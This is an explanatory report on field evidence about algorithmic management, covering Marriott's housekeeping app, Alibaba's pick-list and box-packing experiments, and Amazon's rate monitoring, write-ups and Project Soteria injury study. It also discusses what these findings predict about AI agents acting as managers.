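# Field evidence on algorithmic management and what it predicts about AI agents as managers

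## What algorithmic management is and how its effects are measured

Algorithmic management is the use of software for tasks that a supervisor would otherwise do, such as assigning, timing and scoring work, or hiring, paying and disciplining workers. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hotel housekeeping on demand* (2018) describes an example at the Philadelphia Marriott Downtown, a 23-floor hotel. Housekeepers there used to start the day with a paper list of rooms and choose their own order. Kat Payne, who had eight years in the job, cleaned occupied rooms in the morning, because they were quicker and guests liked to come back to a clean room, and left the checkouts for the afternoon. Then the hotel moved the list to an app, which usually shows a few rooms at most. Housekeepers press one button when they start a room and another when they finish, and the next room may be at the far end of a building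 that spans a city block. Managers can change assignments during the day and see how long each room took.

The app has no data on some things that housekeepers know. Edith Santos, who had worked at the hotel for 24 years, could see a guest leave in the morning and know that the room was free. Soft information is knowledge like this, which a manager or worker has but no database holds. Santos could not act on it because the hotel required her to follow the app. If the hotel had let her clean that room first, her choice would have been an override, which is a human decision that departs from what the algorithm recommended or ordered.

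The term "algorithmic management" dates from 2015. Rani and Williams, in *From Taylorism to Algorithmic Management*, credit it to Lee and colleagues and note that many of the tools continue much older forms of workplace surveillance. Some definitions are broader than others. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* includes any technology that fully or partly automates a manager's traditional tasks, with or without AI, and even technology that only collects data on workers. This definition is broad enough that 90% of the American managers surveyed reported at least one such tool at their firm.

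### Functions and authority

A manager's job can be divided into managerial functions: assigning work, setting pace, monitoring, coaching, hiring, setting pay, and disciplining or dismissing workers. Older lists divide the job differently, such as the five functions that the French engineer Henri Fayol named in 1916 (planning, staffing, commanding, coordinating and controlling). Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) start from Fayol's list in *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts* and judge planning the hardest function to automate, because it means writing the rules that the algorithms then follow.

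A system can carry out a management function without having authority over it. Managerial authority is the right to make a decision about a worker that takes effect unless someone else reverses it. *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (Durbin, 2026) describes a device that recites recipes to restaurant staff, warns managers about low stock and tracks friendliness. According to eWeek's *Burger King’s New AI Assistant Guides Staff, Tracks Politeness*, the software picks out phrases such as "please" and "thank you", and managers see the aggregate figures, which the company says are for coaching. The headset therefore monitors workers but has no authority over them. The Marriott app has more authority, since its room order stands until a manager changes it. The European Union's Platform Work Directive similarly names automated monitoring systems and automated decision-making systems separately.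 Platforms may use neither in a way that puts undue pressure on workers, according to a summary by EU-OSHA (2024), the bloc's workplace safety agency.

Software can also have more or less authority over workers. Baiocco and colleagues discuss a scale by the sociologist Alex Wood, who adapted it from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. It ranks systems by who directs, evaluates and disciplines the worker, who steps in when the system fails, and whether a human can overrule it. The scale runs from a human manager doing everything, through software that assists, to software that no human can overrule. In 2022 Baiocco and colleagues thought the top level purely theoretical, and even the level below it (software that needs no human to intervene) impossible in practice. That judgement now looks less certain, because Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired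 One*, reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had managed the staff of a San Francisco shop and dismissed one of them. The dismissal's level on Wood's scale depends on whether a human could have intervened or overruled it.

### Three kinds of machine

A fixed optimisation rule is a formula that people write in advance. Given a list of jobs and a map, the software compares possible sequences and picks the one with, say, the fewest walking minutes. It ignores anything the formula leaves out. Zanoni, Alberti and colleagues (2025) interviewed a worker at a Belgian car-parts warehouse for *Humans in Digitalised Logistics*. The worker's scanner gave routes chosen for speed regardless of weight, so the worker ended up lifting heavier loads. Such rules are still common. Across the project's nine warehouse companies, AI had no prominent effect on the quality of work.

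Developers train a prediction model on past cases with known outcomes, for instance past hires and whether each was still employed after 90 days. The model fits a formula to these cases that estimates the outcome for a new applicant. Nobody writes the specific rule, and Baiocco and colleagues point out that even the people running such a system may not know what it is. The model outputs a number, and a person or another program must attach a decision to it, such as interviewing everyone whose estimated chance of staying exceeds 60%. The data don't show how the applicants the firm rejected would have done.

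An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools such as email, phone and payments. It is usually built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce and interpret language. Its designers set the goal and the limits but not the individual steps. Because it works in ordinary language, it can also use information that doesn't fit into a database field. Konjen (2025), in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work*, argues that language models can bring peer feedback, team climate and the quality of communication into decisions in ways that earlier text-processing tools could not. For example, a housekeeper could write to an agent that the guest in a certain room has gone out. The agent could learn soft information this way, but only as much as workers are willing to pass on.

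The table sets out what each kind of machine can do in principle, which is a separate matter from how well it does it.

| Function | Fixed optimisation rule | Trained prediction model | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning work | Picks the shortest route or nearest free worker | Forecasts demand, or who will do a task best | Also handles exceptions that workers describe |
| Setting pace | Applies a standard time per task | Estimates a time for this load and site | Discusses and adjusts a target |
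| Monitoring | Counts scans and flags gaps | Scores calls, flags unusual patterns | Reads logs and messages, asks for an explanation |
| Coaching | Shows a set prompt after an error | Selects which tip to show | Holds a conversation |
| Hiring | Screens for minimum requirements | Ranks applicants | Interviews and makes an offer |
| Setting pay | Applies a piece rate or bonus formula | Estimates the pay that will attract enough workers | Negotiates within a budget |
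| Disciplining or dismissing | Issues a warning when a count passes a limit | Estimates who is likely to fall short | Hears the worker's side and sends the notice |

Real products mix the three. For example, a prediction model may estimate how long each job will take, and a fixed rule may then use those estimates to assign the jobs.

### What employers count

Output per hour is the number of finished units divided by the hours worked. The records usually come from the same devices that deliver instructions. Zanoni and colleagues, for example, describe handheld scanners that send instructions to warehouse workers and send back data on their pace, errors and output. Units rarely take equal time, though. A hotel housekeeper needs longer to clean a checkout room than an occupied one. Many firms therefore use engineered labour standards, which DC Velocity, a logistics trade magazine, describes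 as the time a qualified worker needs for a specific task at a normal pace. If the standard is 30 minutes for a checkout room and 20 for an occupied one, a housekeeper who cleans ten checkout rooms and six occupied rooms earns 420 standard minutes, which is a performance of 87.5% over a 480-minute shift. This percentage overstates workers' speed if the standard allows too much time.

Turnover, calculated from payroll records, is the share of workers who leave a job in a given period. If a site employs 200 people on average and 30 leave in a quarter, quarterly turnover is 15%. Turnover includes both quits and dismissals, and a harsh system can raise both. It also changes slowly, so researchers can learn little about it from a study lasting a few weeks.

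Errors here include wrong items, mishandled calls, bad hires, decisions that someone later has to reverse, and injuries. Returns, complaints, audits and accident logs record them. Errors often surface late and in another department's files, so they are easy to leave out of a productivity figure. At the Marriott, guests who felt skipped complained to management, but the app timed only the cleaning. Serious injuries are rare enough that researchers need many workers over a long period to detect a change, and accident logs miss any that workers do not report.

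### Compared with what

The measured effect of algorithmic management depends on the comparator, which may be a human manager, an older system or no management at all. In a hypothetical warehouse, workers on the unsupervised night shift each pick 60 items an hour, while those on the day shift, under a skilled supervisor, each pick 100. The firm installs the same software on both shifts and moves the supervisor elsewhere, and workers on both shifts now pick 80. A study of the night shift would report a gain of a third, a study of the day shift would report a loss of a fifth, and both would be correct. If the software had instead replaced an older program under which workers picked 78, the gain would be under 3%.

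Whether the software saves money also depends on the span of control, which is the number of workers who report to one manager. Say pickers earn £15 an hour and the supervisor £30. Under the software, each item costs 18.75p in wages. Under a supervisor with 20 pickers, it costs 16.5p, including the supervisor's wages, so the software is more expensive even if it is free to use. With only five pickers to a supervisor, the cost rises to 21p an item and the software is cheaper. The two cost the same at eight pickers. A firm with small teams can therefore save money by adopting software that manages people worse than a good supervisor does.

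### How researchers isolate an effect

A field experiment randomly assigns workers or tasks to different conditions in a normal workplace. Because the assignment is random, a large enough difference between the groups must come from the algorithm and whatever was introduced with it. This is the strongest evidence available on cause, but only for that workplace and period. The results can still mislead, because workers in the two groups talk to each other and novelty wears off. If the experimenter randomises tasks, and each worker receives some from the algorithm and some from a person, the study cannot measure the algorithm's effect on turnover, because no worker belongs to only one condition.

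Experiments can also separate the quality of a machine's decisions from people's reaction to having a machine make them. This reaction, called the disclosure effect, is the change in workers' behaviour caused by telling them that a machine, not a person, is judging or directing them. Researchers measure it by giving two groups identical machine decisions and telling only one group that a machine made them.

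Firms seldom randomise who gets a new system. More often they introduce it to different groups at different times, and researchers compare the groups that have it with those still waiting. Suppose site A gets the software in March and its output rises from 70 to 84 units an hour by August, while site B, still waiting, goes from 70 to 77 over the same months. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 14 minus 7, or 7 units an hour. The calculation assumes that without the software, output would have changed by the same amount at both sites. Researchers check whether output followed the same trend at both sites before the rollout, but the estimate can still be misleading if the firm sends new software first to its worst site or its best-run one.

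A before-and-after comparison uses only site A and attributes all 14 units to the software, even if better weather, a new contract or a change in staff caused some of them. Company claims are often of this type. In 2017 the finance chief of Host Hotels and Resorts, which owns a minority stake in the Philadelphia hotel, told investors that productivity was up and cited a technology tool that helped deploy housekeepers more efficiently. Without a comparison group, The Philadelphia Inquirer's readers could not tell how much of the rise was due to the tool. A before-and-after figure can rule out a collapse and perhaps show a very large, sudden jump.

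Zanoni and colleagues conducted 152 interviews inside their nine companies. Interviews like these reveal mechanisms that no output log would contain, such as the unweighted loads, but they cannot measure the size of an effect.

Studies report effect sizes in percentage points and standard deviations, both of which are easy to misread. A percentage-point change is the difference between two percentages. If turnover falls from 20% to 15%, it has fallen by 5 percentage points, or 25% of its starting level. A standard deviation measures how widely people spread around the average. If pickers average 100 items an hour with a standard deviation of 15, and the spread is bell-shaped, roughly two thirds of them pick between 85 and 115. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is then three items an hour, enough to move an average worker to about the 58th percentile of the old distribution. Researchers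 often add a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repeated studies. If the interval includes zero, the system may have had no effect.

### When a past result predicts a future one

A result from one workplace is weak evidence about another unless the work is similar, especially in how much of it the software can count. For example, software can fully record a worker picking an item, but it records poorly how a worker calms an angry customer.

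For a study to predict how an AI agent would perform as a manager, the system studied also needs similar authority. When supervisors can override a system, the measured effect is that of the system and the supervisors together. The supervisors may have blocked its worst decisions or rejected its best ones, so results without them could be worse or better.

Finally, the new machine has to be similar to the old one or better. If a simple rule raised output, an AI agent can apply the same rule, so the gain will probably be at least as large, as long as the firm limits the agent to that job. Failures are harder to project. Where a rule failed because it lacked soft information, an agent may succeed because workers can explain things to it in words. Where a rule failed because people resent taking orders from software, a more capable model may not help, and a disclosure effect measured ten years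 ago could still hold. Newer machines can also fail in new ways. A route planner that ignores weight does so every time, and an engineer can add weight to the formula, whereas an agent's mistakes vary from case to case and are harder to find.

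## Alibaba's warehouses, where a machine hands out the work

Warehouse pickers walk along shelves and collect the items that customers have ordered. Software can record nearly all of this work, so it is a good job for testing what happens when a machine takes over a single managerial function, in this case assigning work. In 2019 the Chinese online retailer Alibaba let researchers run such a test at a warehouse in its network. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports that pickers were about a sixth more efficient when a device assigned their work than when a person did, even though both followed the same rule.

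### The pick-list experiment

Pickers at the warehouse work through one pick list after another, and each list typically has about 20 items. Some lists have heavier items or require more walking across the building, so pickers care about who gets which list, according to *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, an article in McGill University's Delve.

The researchers randomly divided 50 workers into two equal groups. For 15 days, one group received its lists from a person, the distributor, while the other scanned a bar code with a handheld device, which then showed the next list. Both groups then read the lists on a device and collected the items in the usual way. The distributor secretly followed the algorithm's assignments, according to WashU Olin (2021), the business school at Washington University in St. Louis. The researchers made sure that the two groups' lists were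 equally difficult. According to Delve, the algorithm gave out lists at random, without predicting who would complete them fastest.

The researchers measured efficiency on 4,486 lists by combining the number of items on each list with the time a worker took to complete it. Workers with the device were 17.9% more efficient on average than workers with the distributor. The gap was 15.6% after the researchers adjusted for the workers' demographics, the time of day and the actual workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*. This measure doesn't account for accuracy, so a picker who rushed and took some wrong items would still look efficient.

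After their shifts, workers also rated how fairly the warehouse assigned lists. Those with the device gave ratings 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations higher than those with the distributor. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, the average worker with the device gave a higher rating than about 83% of the workers with the distributor. Both differences lasted beyond each worker's first day in the experiment, so first-day novelty can't fully explain them.

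### What the workers reacted to

The bar code led one group to believe that an algorithm chose their lists, and the handover led the other to believe that a person did. Since the same rule produced both groups' lists, the experiment measured the effect of disclosure, not whether software assigns work better than a manager would. The effect was also unusually favourable to the machine. A firm that replaces a supervisor with software usually changes both the rule and the workers' beliefs, and the new rule can be worse. This apparently happened at a Peruvian government agency, where automated assignment lowered output.

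Bai and colleagues attribute the gain to the pickers' sense of fairness. A distributor could give the light lists to friends, so a picker who gets three heavy lists in a row from a person may suspect favoritism and slow down, while the same three lists from a device look like bad luck. Psychologists call this procedural justice, the idea that people judge the process that produced a result as well as the result itself. At Alibaba the two processes produced equal lists, so the pickers' doubts about the distributor were mistaken, but they could still have affected how hard the pickers worked.

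Some of the data fit this explanation well. The gain was largest among workers who were more sensitive to fairness in general, and WashU Olin reports that it was also larger among more educated workers and those who cared more about how difficult their lists were. The device simply being more convenient than a person would not obviously explain why the gain was concentrated in these groups.

The evidence is thin, though. The researchers collected 108 daily questionnaires, about two per worker over 15 days, and splitting 50 people by education or by sensitivity to fairness leaves very small groups. They also randomised the source of the lists, not the workers' sense of fairness, so they can show that the source changed both ratings and speed, but they can't be certain that the ratings explain the speed. For example, getting a list from a person may involve a short queue or a chat. If any of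 that time counted towards the list, part of the gap in speed would come from the handover and not from fairness.

If the fairness explanation is right, the gain depends on workers believing that the machine assigns lists without favouritism or discretion. This is easy to believe of a device that only hands out lists. An AI agent could swap a heavy list for a light one when a picker has a sore back. But the other pickers would then have reason to wonder whether colleagues were getting lighter lists by persuading the agent, and some of the advantage over a human distributor could disappear.

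### Fifty pickers, two weeks and one distributor

The researchers caution that the sample was small. The 4,486 lists make it look larger than it is, because the researchers randomised workers, and one fast picker speeds up all of the 90 or so lists that he or she completes. The reliability of the result depends on how much two groups of 25 pickers could differ by chance. As a rough guide, Sheveleva, Jones and Harris (2023), in *It does not matter how hard you work*, estimated that lasting differences in productivity between workers at a British retailer's warehouse had a standard deviation of about 22%.

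If Alibaba's pickers vary as much, the typical chance difference between two groups of 25 (the standard error) is 22% multiplied by the square root of 2/25, or about 6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far on either side of the estimate, so a measured gain of 15.6% could reflect a true gain of anywhere from 3% to 28%. Adjusting for demographics would narrow this range a little. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Bai and colleagues got similar results in a second field experiment with different warehouse workers, which makes a fluke much less likely.

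Fifteen days is also too short to show what happens once pickers are used to the device. They might stop thinking about who assigns their lists, and the gain would fade, or they might learn to distrust the machine after enough heavy lists. Delve notes that low perceived fairness can lead workers to leave, so a process that seems fairer might help keep them, but nobody tested this at the warehouse.

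The warehouse paid its pickers by the hour, so a heavy list meant more effort but no less pay. Hourly pay also lets workers who feel badly treated slow down without losing earnings that day. Workers on piece rates would lose money by slowing down, so suspicion of a distributor might affect their output less. But a run of heavy lists would cut their pay, giving them more reason to be suspicious. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

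The biggest problem is that no group in the experiment kept working the old way. Before the experiment, according to UCLA Anderson Review, pickers took a printed list from a pile on a table. Nobody chose their lists for them, so the human distributor was also new to them. Suppose pickers with the distributor completed 100 items an hour and pickers with the device completed 116. If pickers using the pile would also have completed 116, the device added nothing and the distributor slowed people down. If they would have completed 100, the whole gain came from the device. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases. Pickers with the distributor may also have noticed colleagues scanning bar codes and wondered why a person was choosing lists for them.

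The distributor was also a very limited kind of manager, only handing out lists that the algorithm produced. A real supervisor might know which picker is new or injured, and might move people around when an aisle gets crowded. The result is good evidence for a firm considering a device to replace people who hand out interchangeable tasks, but it offers little evidence about replacing a supervisor who also does other things.

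### How hidden differences in tasks distort the numbers

Bai and colleagues took care to equalise the difficulty of the lists, and the Cardiff study shows why this was necessary. Workers at the British warehouse unpack deliveries and move the products into storage, which is called decanting. For each transaction, the firm's system recorded the worker, the product, the number of units and the time in seconds. Sheveleva and colleagues analysed 2.6 million of these transactions, by 540 workers over 230 days.

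Which product a worker was handling explained over half of the variation in productivity, while differences between workers explained only 12%. The average worker was 4.6 times as productive on easy products (90th percentile of ease) as on difficult ones (10th percentile). On products of average difficulty, a worker at the 90th percentile of productivity was only 1.9 times as productive as one at the 10th. These workers had the same job and used the same technology, so a firm that looked only at units per hour could easily judge a worker to be good when they had just been given easy products.

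Most productivity studies lack records of each task, so their estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose a picker collects 120 items an hour from easy lists and 60 from hard ones. If the picker spends half the day on each kind, the average is 90 an hour. Then a new system arrives during a run of easy orders, and the picker spends 80% of the day on easy lists. The average rises to 108, a 20% gain that is larger than the one at Alibaba but has nothing to do with the system.

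Chance differences of this kind mostly even out over enough lists, but systematic ones don't. If a supervisor gives the hardest lists to the best pickers, software that ranks people by raw speed would flag those pickers as poor performers. Workers can also influence which tasks they get. The British firm paid bonuses for output above a threshold, and its managers suspected that employees were trying to influence which products the delivery truck drivers brought them. A rule that assigns tasks at random and records the assignments would remove both this opportunity and the suspicion of favouritism.

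The Alibaba experiment is well protected against such distortions because the researchers assigned workers at random, kept the lists equally difficult and adjusted for workload. The adjustments still reduced the measured gain by more than two percentage points.

### Fairness in other settings

Bai and colleagues also asked more than 200 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to imagine that they were pickers receiving a list in one of the two ways. They too rated the algorithm as fairer, and a second online experiment had a similar result. This suggests that the belief isn't peculiar to one Chinese warehouse. But the participants only imagined the work, so these experiments didn't test the gain in efficiency.

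Studies that ask people to imagine an algorithmic manager often disagree with case studies of people who have one. *Algorithmic Management*, a research project summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, suggests that the limitations of each method may explain the disagreement. It proposes running field experiments on sites like Mechanical Turk, where people can do paid work under a real algorithmic manager.

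Margalit and Raviv designed an experiment of this kind, *The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance*, and registered their plan in February 2023, before collecting any data. They planned to recruit at least 1,300 Mechanical Turk workers and expected about 640 to finish. They would tell some workers that a computer algorithm had assigned them to a task, and others that a member of the HR team had. In each group, some workers would get a well-paid task they wanted and others a badly paid one they did not. The workers would then rate eight comments about the future of fashion from very negative to very positive. The researchers would count the errors and ask the workers how much they had enjoyed the task and what they would charge to do another one.

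Margalit and Raviv's predictions about effort conflict with the Alibaba result. They expected people to put in more effort for a human manager than for an algorithm, whether or not the assignment was welcome, although they thought the difference would be negligible if workers cared mainly about pay and the task. They also expected an unwelcome assignment to reduce satisfaction more if it came from a person, which fits the idea that people take a human's decision more personally. These are hypotheses from a registration that has no results, so they are not evidence for or against the fairness finding. Even the completed experiment would test that finding only indirectly, because its fairness question is about pay, not how the manager assigned tasks.

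There is evidence that workers can accept a machine's decisions even when they are worse off. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared AI and human managers whose evaluations affected workers' wages. The AI manager scored people more harshly, and their wages were 40% lower, but their motivation did not suffer. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a weaker emotional response to evaluation by an AI than by a person. They warn that a machine's apparent impartiality could make exploitation easier, because a boss who cuts wages normally has to face angry workers. Fairness ratings at Alibaba also depended on who seemed to be making the decision, though the device's users there got no better or worse lists than anyone else. High fairness ratings are therefore poor evidence that a system treats people well.

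Algorithmic management may also affect how workers treat each other. TUM School of Management (2024) describes research in which workers under algorithmic management gave their peers about 20% less advice, although the quality of their own work was no different. Measuring each picker's efficiency on their own lists would miss this loss. It might not matter much among experienced pickers, who mostly work alone, but it could matter a lot for new ones who learn the building from their colleagues.

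According to UCLA Anderson Review, pickers seem to want equal treatment above all, whereas people in some other jobs want a manager to value what they personally contribute. A machine that treats everyone as interchangeable is a good fit for pickers but probably a poor one for those other workers.

### When packers choose a different box

Alibaba's software gives packers much more detailed orders than it gives pickers. It prescribes which items go in which box, and in what sequence. Such algorithms are designed to leave as little empty space as possible. Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division, and found that they departed from the instructions for about 5.8% of packages. According to a summary by Imdahl (2023), in *Human-AI Interaction in Supply Chain Decision-Making*,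 the packers switched to a larger box in about three quarters of these cases, and switching added about 50% to the packing time.

The researchers identified two reasons for the overrides. In information deviations, the worker has a better solution because they have soft information that the algorithm lacks. For example, a packer might see that a coat folds much smaller than its listed dimensions. In complexity deviations, the algorithm's solution would work, but the packer dislikes it, can't carry it out exactly or decides not to. An order with many items or unusual shapes may fit into the small box in only a few ways, and using a bigger box can be easier than finding one of them.

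The researchers changed the algorithm rather than taking the usual approach of training or forcing packers to follow its instructions. They used machine learning to predict for which orders packers were likely to switch to a larger box, and the new algorithm prescribed a larger box for those orders from the start. All other packages kept the instructions produced by the original, fixed optimisation rule.

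They tested this in a field experiment between 27 August and 9 September 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages, randomly assigning each order to the new algorithm or Alibaba's original one. Among packages where the model predicted a switch, packers moved 24.5% to a larger box under the new algorithm, compared with 30.1% under the original. The abstract in *Management Science* gives slightly different figures, 23.8% and 29.5%, but the drop is almost the same. Average packing time for these packages fell by 4.5%. The sample is far larger than the pick-list experiment's, so chance is much less of a worry.

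Fewer switches probably account for only about half of the time saved. If a switch adds 50% to packing time, preventing switches in 5.6% of the targeted packages would cut their average time by about 2.4%. The rest of the saving may come from packers who would have followed the original instructions and struggled with the small box. If so, counting overrides understates the trouble a bad instruction causes, because some workers follow it anyway.

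The saving over the whole warehouse is smaller than 4.5%. Workers switched to a larger box for roughly 4.4% of all packages (three quarters of 5.8%). If 30% of the targeted packages had such a switch, the targeted packages made up at most about 15% of the total. A 4.5% saving on them would be under 1% of all packing time, unless they take much longer to pack than the rest. Even so, Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports that Alibaba could save more than $2.6 million a year because it ships so many packages. Larger boxes may cost more in material, but the time saved is worth more than the extra cost.

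The experiment compared the new algorithm with an older one, so it can't show whether software directs packing better than a human supervisor would. Because it randomised orders rather than workers, it also can't show effects on turnover or on workers' sense of fairness. It does show that a firm can use overrides as data. The model needed only a record of when packers had switched, not their reasons.

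One drawback is that the new algorithm predicts switches without distinguishing good reasons from bad ones. If packers take larger boxes because the small one doesn't work, the algorithm has learned something useful about the items. If they do it because they are tired, the firm is paying for extra cardboard to accommodate them, which may still be worthwhile. An AI agent could ask the packer for the reason and correct the coat's dimensions in the database, though workers might not always answer honestly. Both approaches work only if packers are free to use a different box. If Alibaba had enforced every instruction, as the Marriott did with its housekeepers' room order, it would have had no switches to learn from.

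## Amazon's warehouses, where software sets the pace and flags slow workers

Software in Amazon's American warehouses assigns work, as it did at Alibaba, but it also times workers, compares them with each other and starts disciplinary action against the slowest. The fullest public account is *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), by the majority staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP). The committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, accused Amazon of putting speed before safety. Amazon replied that the investigation had twisted outdated information to fit a false narrative.

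Staff on the Senate investigation interviewed 135 workers and heard from nearly 500 in all. People who contact such an investigation are more likely than their colleagues to have had bad experiences at work, so their accounts are good evidence of how the system operates but not of how often it harms workers.

### From a scan to a written warning

Workers scan the items they handle, and the software records the time of each scan. It uses these times to calculate a rate, the number of items per hour, and a "takt time", the number of seconds between scans. One worker had to keep his average takt time at 13 seconds or less, or at least about 277 items an hour. The timer kept running while he stretched, used the toilet or dealt with a broken machine.

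The company then compares each worker's rate with an expected rate, which it bases on what the team at a site achieves in a given week, adjusted for things like the season. Pickers at sites with robots told the Senate HELP Committee that their expected rates were 350 to 450 items an hour. Some workers who seal small orders into envelopes had a target of 600 an hour, or one every six seconds, for the nine working hours of a ten-hour shift.

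Amazon denies that it has fixed quotas. The expected rate varies by site, job and week, but workers who fall too far below it can still lose their jobs. Unlike an engineered labour standard, a standard that follows the team's output can rise when workers speed up. If pickers who average 280 items an hour speed up to 300 because they fear a warning, Amazon may expect 300 from then on.

Each week, the company compares people doing the same job at the same site, and the slowest 5% may face discipline. The process covers only entry-level workers who have spent at least five hours on that job during the week and at least 160 hours at Amazon. To be flagged in 2020, a worker also had to be working at half the expected rate or less, but the committee could not find out whether this condition still applies. At a site with 200 pickers and an expected rate of 300 items an hour, without this condition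 the software would flag the ten slowest pickers every week, even if all ten picked 290 an hour. With it, the software would flag only those of the ten who picked 150 or fewer, and in some weeks that might be nobody.

Flagged workers receive automatic write-ups, and repeated write-ups lead to dismissal, although Amazon told the committee that it dismisses very few people this way. The system follows a fixed rule that ranks people and applies a cut-off, so it doesn't require AI.

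The software also adds up idle time. Idle time without a valid reason counts as "unknown idle time" when it totals at least 30 minutes, and as "time off task" when it totals more than an hour. Human managers have a larger part in judging idle time. In December 2023, a worker at a warehouse in Washington State had 48 minutes of unknown idle time and said it came from several trips to the toilet. The manager excused 14 minutes for walking there and back, and the worker got a written warning for the other 34.

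### What the human managers still do

Low-level managers at several sites also have to "audit" the slowest workers on each shift. A program called Apollo assigns the audits and supplies questions for the manager to ask, such as whether the worker can name the expected rate. The software therefore directs supervisors as well as workers. One manager described pressure from her own bosses, who blamed poor results on missed audits.

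Managers can soften the rules or use them selectively. One told the Senate HELP Committee that when a site was short of staff, managers kept workers who had reached the number of write-ups that usually led to dismissal, if Human Resources agreed. An internal chart shows far fewer write-ups for speed in the last months of 2019, when Amazon needs the most workers, and a sharp rise in the first week of January. Some workers concluded that the company uses discipline to shrink its workforce after the holidays. The chart is consistent with that explanation, but also with Amazon easing enforcement during its busiest season.

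Managers are also needed because the records are incomplete. For *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) spent two years studying Amazon's warehouse workers and interviewed 16 of them. They found gaps between the work people did and the work the system recorded, which someone had to resolve. For example, a packer who clears a jammed conveyor belt is working but scans nothing. Whether the packer gets a warning depends on soft information, in this case the manager's knowledge of the jam.

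The software therefore has the most authority over speed, because it issues write-ups without a manager having to propose them. People have more authority over idle time and dismissal.

### How much output the system adds

There seems to be no public estimate of how much output Amazon gains from setting expected rates and disciplining slow workers. The committee obtained some figures that look relevant, but none measures this gain.

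Workers can play games on their workstation screens in which they advance by working faster. Amazon's auditing software displays a message to managers that workers who play become 20% more productive over time than those who don't. Amazon describes the games as voluntary, so the difference may arise because fast workers are more willing to play. An internal analysis also examined how fast pickers could go without more injuries. It proposed raising their rate from 282 items an hour to 341, but only with several other changes, including many more write-ups and over seven times as much unpaid time off. The higher rate was a calculation, and the committee found no evidence that Amazon tried the proposal.

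In 2020, Amazon stopped speed-related discipline for about seven months, which gave it a good opportunity to measure the effect on output. The documents that the committee saw show that workers' idle time went up, but they don't cover output. Senior leaders later rejected several safety proposals because the changes might reduce productivity, so they evidently believed that the pressure raised output. To measure any gain, Amazon would have to suspend the discipline at randomly chosen sites and compare them with the rest.

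### Project Soteria and the 2020 pause

In early March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, Amazon stopped monitoring warehouse workers' rates and gave them unlimited unpaid time off. About two weeks later it also paused write-ups for speed and quality. Injuries fell 40% below their 2019 level. The company set up a research team, Project Soteria, to find out why.

The team analysed more than four million data points on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks. It tested 42 variables, including weight lifted, number of orders, past injuries and disciplinary write-ups. Injuries were more likely where workers handled more items per hour. At some sites a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first write-up for speed, and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team suggested that this was because workers who fear dismissal may rush. It also concluded that the pause helped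 reduce injuries, and that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off cut the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

The pandemic makes it hard to know whether the pause caused the fall. Orders, staffing and leave all changed within weeks, and Amazon appears to have paused the write-ups everywhere at once, so no group of warehouses could serve as a comparison. Unlimited leave also let workers who felt sore stay at home without penalty. Workers weren't free of discipline during the pause, because managers issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety. Unlimited leave ended on 1 May, but speed write-ups returned only in October, so for five months the pause continued without unlimited leave. A statistical model can use that gap, but it can't fully replace a comparison group.

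The doubling of risk after a write-up has a different weakness, because some of the workers Soteria counted as injured after a write-up may have been hurt before it. For example, a picker might hurt a shoulder, keep working at half speed, get a write-up in the second week and report the injury in the third. The data would then show the write-up first, although the injury caused it.

Amazon rejects the study, saying its expert economists found it flawed and inaccurate. The economists belonged to an internal team called Core AI, which re-examined Soteria's data in 2022 and found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries. In its analysis, workers who averaged 250 items an hour had nearly half the injury rate of those who averaged 100. The team proposed that some people have a greater "frailty", meaning that they are both slower and more likely to get hurt.

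Core AI's result has the same problem as Soteria's. The picker with the sore shoulder would appear in its data as a slow worker with an injury, and Core AI acknowledged that it couldn't follow individuals over time to check for this. It also had no data on expected rates. It conceded that a high target might make people rush and so cause more injuries per item, which is what Soteria's critics and supporters disagree about. Austin Nichols, a member of Core AI, testified in 2023 that Soteria had not controlled for confounding factors. His objection is fair, but it doesn't show that speed is harmless.

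Soteria proposed a pilot that could have settled much of the dispute. It would have added a 10-to-15-second gap before each new robot arrived with its shelves, slowing the work at robotic sites. Core AI recommended against the pilot, and Amazon dropped it.

An earlier pilot suggests that making the work safer may reduce output less than the company's leaders feared. Between April and June 2021, a Washington warehouse moved pickers to another job for at least a quarter of each shift. Initial results showed 50% fewer musculoskeletal disorders (injuries to muscles, nerves, tendons and joints). The pickers' average rate fell from 300 to 260 items an hour at first, but by the end it was higher than at the start. The pilot covered one site for three months, so neither result is precise. The Senate HELP Committee found no evidence that Amazon made the programme permanent.

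Leaders also rejected the Soteria team's request to keep the pause in discipline for slow work. When discipline resumed in October 2020, the company followed the team's suggestion to cut the share of workers eligible for a speed write-up from 5% to 3%, but it later restored the 5% share.

The committee had limited evidence. It first learned of Soteria from testimony in a court-like hearing in Washington State. Amazon then gave it only eight internal documents on its injury studies, all of which the committee had to request by name. They included no emails and nothing on Soteria from before August 2020. The committee reports seeing no evidence of a change. Amazon may have made the change without disclosing it, although it had 18 months to tell the committee.

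### Injury rates after the pause

Amazon argues more broadly that if speed caused injuries, they would have risen as delivery became faster. Instead, its rate of recordable injuries, those that need more than basic first aid, fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023.

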